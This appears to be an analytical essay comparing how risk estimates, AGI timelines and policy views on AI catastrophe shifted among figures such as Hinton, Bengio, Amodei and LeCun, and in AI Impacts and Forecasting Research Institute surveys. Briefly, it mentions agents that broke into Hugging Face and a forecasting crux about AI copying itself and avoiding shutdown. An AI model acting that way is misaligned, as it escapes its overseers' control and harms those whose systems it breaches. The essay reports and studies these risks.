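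Critics most often judge sincerity by actions, and the companies do worst on that test. Olson argued that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt Anthropic's most advanced research, especially on AI that builds its own successors. She noted that leading biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend some gene-splicing experiments, and argued that Anthropic could still be extremely valuable if it concentrated on helping businesses use existing models. In September, Legum saw no real sign that Anthropic was restraining itself. His assessment is now partly out of date, because Anthropic has since delayed its next round of pretraining by at least six weeks. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It paused some training in 2026, but in 2025 it had subpoenaed non-profits that campaign for AI safety. OpenAI said it had become suspicious of them after Musk sued it.

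A person can believe that AI may kill everyone and still think that stopping alone would make this more likely. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) defends this position. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to stay ahead, stop together shortly before superintelligence, and use the time their lead gives them to do alignment research with the help of very advanced AI. A company following this plan would race for years, just like a company that cared only about winning.

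Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), arguing that Alexander's plan, though far more careful in tone, was in practice the same as the openly nationalistic case for building powerful AI first. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up a dangerous technology to stay ahead of the bad guys. Outsiders can tell the two apart only if the leading company eventually gives up its lead even though its rivals have not agreed to stop. Six weeks is a small start, and Amodei has made most of his proposed limits depend on other companies and governments.

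Bengio wrote in his October letter that the chief executives' actions "are not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice". He was accusing them of fatalism, not of inventing the danger. He quoted Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" inside the labs, where people expect the race to continue whatever they do and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. A frightened company head who feels this way will keep building, as will one who isn't frightened, so continuing to build doesn't show whether a stated fear is sincere.

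## Whether the camps moved together or apart

The table compares what all eight figures have said in public, since outsiders cannot check what a company head privately believes. It gives each figure's statements closest to early 2023, mid-2025 and late 2026, with a date in brackets if the closest one came at another time. A dash marks a gap in the comparison and does not mean the person had no opinion.

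| | Period | Probability of catastrophe | Timeline | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hinton** | Early 2023 | 10% (autumn) | Sooner than his old 30–50 years | Cooperation between countries; no "simple solution" |
| | Mid-2025 | 10–20% | Ten years or less | Regulation; AI that cares about people |
| | Late 2026 | 10–20% | Perhaps ten years or less | Government testing of models |
| **Bengio** | Early 2023 | 20% (July) | 5–20 years | Six-month pause, regulation |
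| | Mid-2025 | Even 1% is too much (October) | 5–10 years (September) | A safe design for AI |
| | Late 2026 | No new figure | – | Safe design, backed by a treaty |
| **Yudkowsky** | Early 2023 | Above 90% | – | Indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs |
| | Mid-2025 | Near-certain if anyone builds superintelligence by current methods | – | Worldwide ban |
| | Late 2026 | – | – | Worldwide ban |
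| **Christiano** | Early 2023 | 22% takeover; 46% irreversible damage | 40% by 2040 (October) | – |
| | Mid-2025 | – | – | – |
| | Late 2026 | About 10% takeover within a year | One-third within a year, without a slowdown | Halt work on training algorithms until they are secure |
| **Altman** | Early 2023 | None published | – | Licences for large models |
| | Mid-2025 | None published | "A few thousand days" (2024) | Solve alignment, then spread superintelligence widely |
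| | Late 2026 | None published | – | Shared limits on capability |
| **Amodei** | Early 2023 | 10–25% (October) | – | Safety testing, control of chips |
| | Mid-2025 | 25% (September) | – | Transparency standard |
| | Late 2026 | 10–25%, as reported | Self-improvement has begun | Slower progress, required by law |
| **Musk** | Early 2023 | Small, above zero | – | Six-month pause |
| | Mid-2025 | 10–20% (March) | – | – |
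| | Late 2026 | 10% | AI exceeds all human intelligence in about five years (July) | Labs test each other's models; no pause |
| **LeCun** | Early 2023 | Near zero | No design yet for dog-level AI | Regulate products, not research |
| | Mid-2025 | "Complete B.S." (October 2024) | 5–10 years for a new method, then longer (November) | Built-in guardrails, open models |
| | Late 2026 | Near zero | Gradual progress, no date | Open models |

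### Timelines shortened, with a detour

Hinton, Bengio and Christiano have each given comparable dates over time, and all three now expect very capable AI much sooner than they once did. LeCun's estimate shortened in 2024 and lengthened a little in 2025. The other four have not given two comparable dates, although Altman and Amodei say progress has sped up. Timelines have clearly shortened among the worried researchers and probably among company heads, but hardly at all for LeCun.

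Three dates are too few to show whether forecasts changed direction in between. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters with good records. In 2023 and 2024 they tended to move their AGI dates earlier. During 2025 only Benjamin Todd did so, while others, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

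They moved further that autumn, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of their scenario. They forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had recently given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development.

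In 2025 these forecasters moved their predicted dates later, which counts in their favour because it shows they will revise in either direction. But they read the same reports and one another's posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

The calmer statements of 2025 may also partly reflect fashion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that by 2025 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

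### Probabilities mostly stayed put

Christiano is the only one of the eight whose estimate clearly rose in late 2026. Hinton has repeated 10–20% since 2024, and Amodei's 25% was already the top of his range in 2023. Musk's estimate rose between 2023 and 2024, when he adopted Hinton's, and has not risen since. Bengio stopped giving a figure. Yudkowsky's and LeCun's estimates are so close to 100% and 0% that any change would hardly show in percentage points. Altman has never published an estimate. The closest he came in September 2026 was to say that navigating the risks "is something that could go very wrong", as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

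Headlines make the changes look much larger than they are. Christiano had already put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, but Semafor summed up his September statement by saying that he "now sees" a meaningful risk of losing control of AI, which could easily suggest that he had seen little risk before. What was new in the statement was that the loss of control might come "in the very near term".

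Timelines shortened considerably, but most probabilities did not rise. A shorter timeline has little effect on an estimate without a deadline if the person already expected AGI to arrive eventually. Amodei's estimate has no deadline and Hinton's often has none, so their numbers could reasonably stay steady as timelines shortened.

### Policy changed the most

In early 2023, Altman opposed the pause letter and Amodei thought slowing down made little sense. By September 2026 both men, who head the companies with the most advanced models, were asking for limits on the speed of progress, which brought them much closer on policy to worried researchers such as Bengio and Christiano. Musk moved in the opposite direction, signing the pause letter but later deciding that a halt would probably be a mistake. LeCun still objects to restrictions on research and open models.

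Some of their employees had taken this position earlier. In July 2026, 1,171 staff of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. The signatories wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" and lacked the means to do so, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

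The two groups have also begun to write together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) includes Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark of Anthropic as coauthors. Company scientists and their best-known critics now treat recursive self-improvement as a shared problem, although coauthoring a paper does not show that their risk estimates agree.

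An academic who attended an October 2026 meeting run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI explains part of this in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). University researchers used to avoid talking about the distant future because their field had a reputation for overpromising. They are still more cautious than other people who worry about AI, but models can already do so much that the discussion needs little speculation. The academic adds that some colleagues expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon, "but otherwise seem to live their lives as before".

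The camps are still far apart. Amodei wants to build superintelligence more slowly, while Yudkowsky wants nobody to build it. The agreement is also mostly American. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

### What thousands of researchers answered

Eight famous people are a poor guide to what ordinary AI researchers think. The best record comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, though it didn't publish the 2024 results until 2026. Each participant answers a random selection of the questions, which keeps the survey short and lets AI Impacts compare different wordings.

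In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the combined forecast was an even chance that within 37 years, or by about 2059, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the survey a year later, after ChatGPT came out, the date for an even chance was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

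Respondents also estimated how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI is to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the median answer in 2022 as 5%. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports the same median for 2023, with a mean of 9%. The typical researcher's estimate of catastrophe therefore did not change, although their forecast for the arrival of human-level AI moved about 12 years earlier.

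| Survey | Respondents | Median estimate of an extinction-level outcome | Even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | About 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% on three wordings, 10% on one | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | At least 10% on one wording | – |

The wording of the question matters a good deal. The "extremely bad" question asks people to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. A second question asks how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to this second question in 2023 was also 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. A third version adds a limit of 100 years, and a fourth asks about people's inability to control advanced AI. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that only one of the four versions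 had a median of 10%.

This makes the 2024 result hard to interpret. Alexander's figure, that over half of respondents gave at least 10%, means the median was at least 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a comparable share of between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version. The typical estimate has at least doubled if the new result comes from a version that previously had a median of 5%, but it may not have changed if the result comes from the version whose median was already 10%. AI Impacts called its results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so timelines apparently shortened again. All of these answers predate the agents and the mathematics of 2026.

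Dates depend on wording even more than probabilities do. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date by which machines had an even chance of being able to do every task was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. No single date from these surveys is very reliable, but changes in the answers to an identically worded question are still informative.

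Views on the speed of AI progress seem to have changed more. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 675 researchers which rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate and 38% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. The size of the change is uncertain because the questions and samples differ, but the shift matches what happened among the eight.

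### Whether the surveys measure real worry

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 took part. A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that unworried researchers were less likely to open the survey. If every researcher who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 38–51% to about 6–8%. That extreme case is very unlikely, but the true share could be well below the published one. The bias could also run the other way, because people who choose a career in AI tend to be hopeful about it.

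Some participants object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

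For RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team instead let researchers describe their worries in their own words and sorted thousands of replies by hand. Most were worried about more immediate, social problems rather than extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance when asked may still mention misinformation or surveillance first.

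*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about it. Bengio's history fits the first explanation, but LeCun has heard the arguments for years and rejects them.

Researchers' views may also depend on where they work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Many considered automating AI research the field's most urgent risk, but company and university researchers disagreed about whether it would lead to explosive growth.

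### Forecasters who debated and did not converge

If the camps disagreed only because they had heard different arguments, a long discussion should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested this twice.

In a tournament from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated various risks to humanity. Some were experts on those risks and 89 were superforecasters. They first made their own estimates, then worked in teams, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

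The institute then picked 22 people for a closer study in 2023, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical. They looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change one side's mind. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.12%. The most useful near-term crux was whether evaluators would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap.

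The two sides were much closer about the long run. The worried group put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including but not limited to extinction, at about 40%, and the sceptics put it at about 30%. So much of their disagreement was about how soon and how suddenly AI could overpower people. If the sceptics shortened their timelines, their estimates for this century should rise a great deal. LeCun's estimate would not rise, because he doubts that superhuman AI would be dangerous, whenever it arrives.

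The agents that broke into Hugging Face did several of the things described in the best crux question, though people could still shut them down. Asking the same 22 people again would be a good way to find out whether sceptics respond to the evidence they had said would matter.

Tournament participants also predicted how well AI would score by June 2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and those forecasts can now be checked. The experts underestimated progress, giving the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Like Todd's review, this is a limited reason to put less trust in the lower extinction estimates.

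In June 2025 the institute began regularly asking a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same kinds of questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the panel's superforecasters qualified through their results in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so their answers are more considered than a remark in an interview.

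The panel's best-known result appears in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from a survey that closed on 11 May. It defines AGI as an affordable system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. For someone who gave the median expert's answers, the overall chances are

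by 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%

by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%

Kokotajlo and Lifland's milestone for 2027 is narrower, because an AI could excel at AI research before it could replace every lawyer and accountant. Even so, the two groups clearly expect different futures.

Despite the title, the institute had no earlier answers to compare these dates with. It did repeat a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Over nine months, the average expected score rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed slightly, while the public fell further behind both groups.

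People can expect AI to become more important without becoming more afraid of it. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### Who gets noticed

The panel's figures show how news coverage can exaggerate a change of opinion. On the repeated question, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% gave an answer more than one point higher, and 11% gave one more than one point lower. Among the 264 people who answered both times, that would be about 40 whose answers rose and 29 whose answers fell. A reporter looking for experts who had changed their minds about AI's importance could interview all 40 and none of the other 224.

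Estimates of risk tend to get more attention when they change. Hinton's reversal in 2023 made news around the world, while a researcher whose estimate stayed at 5% had nothing new to announce. People who keep their views are seldom asked again, so their old statements keep circulating as if they were current. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) supported its case with Bengio's 20% estimate, which was over two years old, and Altman's 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity.

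New figures also become prominent because of what they believe. Few people outside the industry had heard of Jacob Coxon before he resigned. Two days later, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presented nine experts who warned that AI could kill everyone soon. Nobody publishes such lists of experts who are not alarmed. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) points out that systems which improve parts of themselves are not yet proof that general intelligence will accelerate without limit, but a qualification like that is unlikely to get prominent news coverage.

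The average estimate can rise when new people join the debate, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five well-known people give 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%, an average of 10%. If two more become famous for estimates of 50% and 80%, the average rises to about 26%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* makes the same point about timelines, and tracks individuals for this reason. AI Impacts' surveys have a milder form of the problem, because different researchers answer each year.

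Audiences can be self-selected too. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, attendees' median answer to a question much like AI Impacts' was in the 40–60% band, about ten times the median among AI researchers. The organisers' slight changes to the wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are also likely to be worried about extinction already.

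These effects mostly make opinion look more alarmed than it is, but money and fame can also amplify confident optimists. The team that ran a large survey of AI researchers complained that the range of opinion was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Tech Brew (2025) quotes them as counting company leaders and evangelists for the technology among those few.

Among the eight, the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are the fairest small sample, because the judges chose them for their research, not their views on risk. Two of them became alarmed within a few months of each other in 2023, and the third has dismissed the danger throughout. Three people are too few to show how common either response is.
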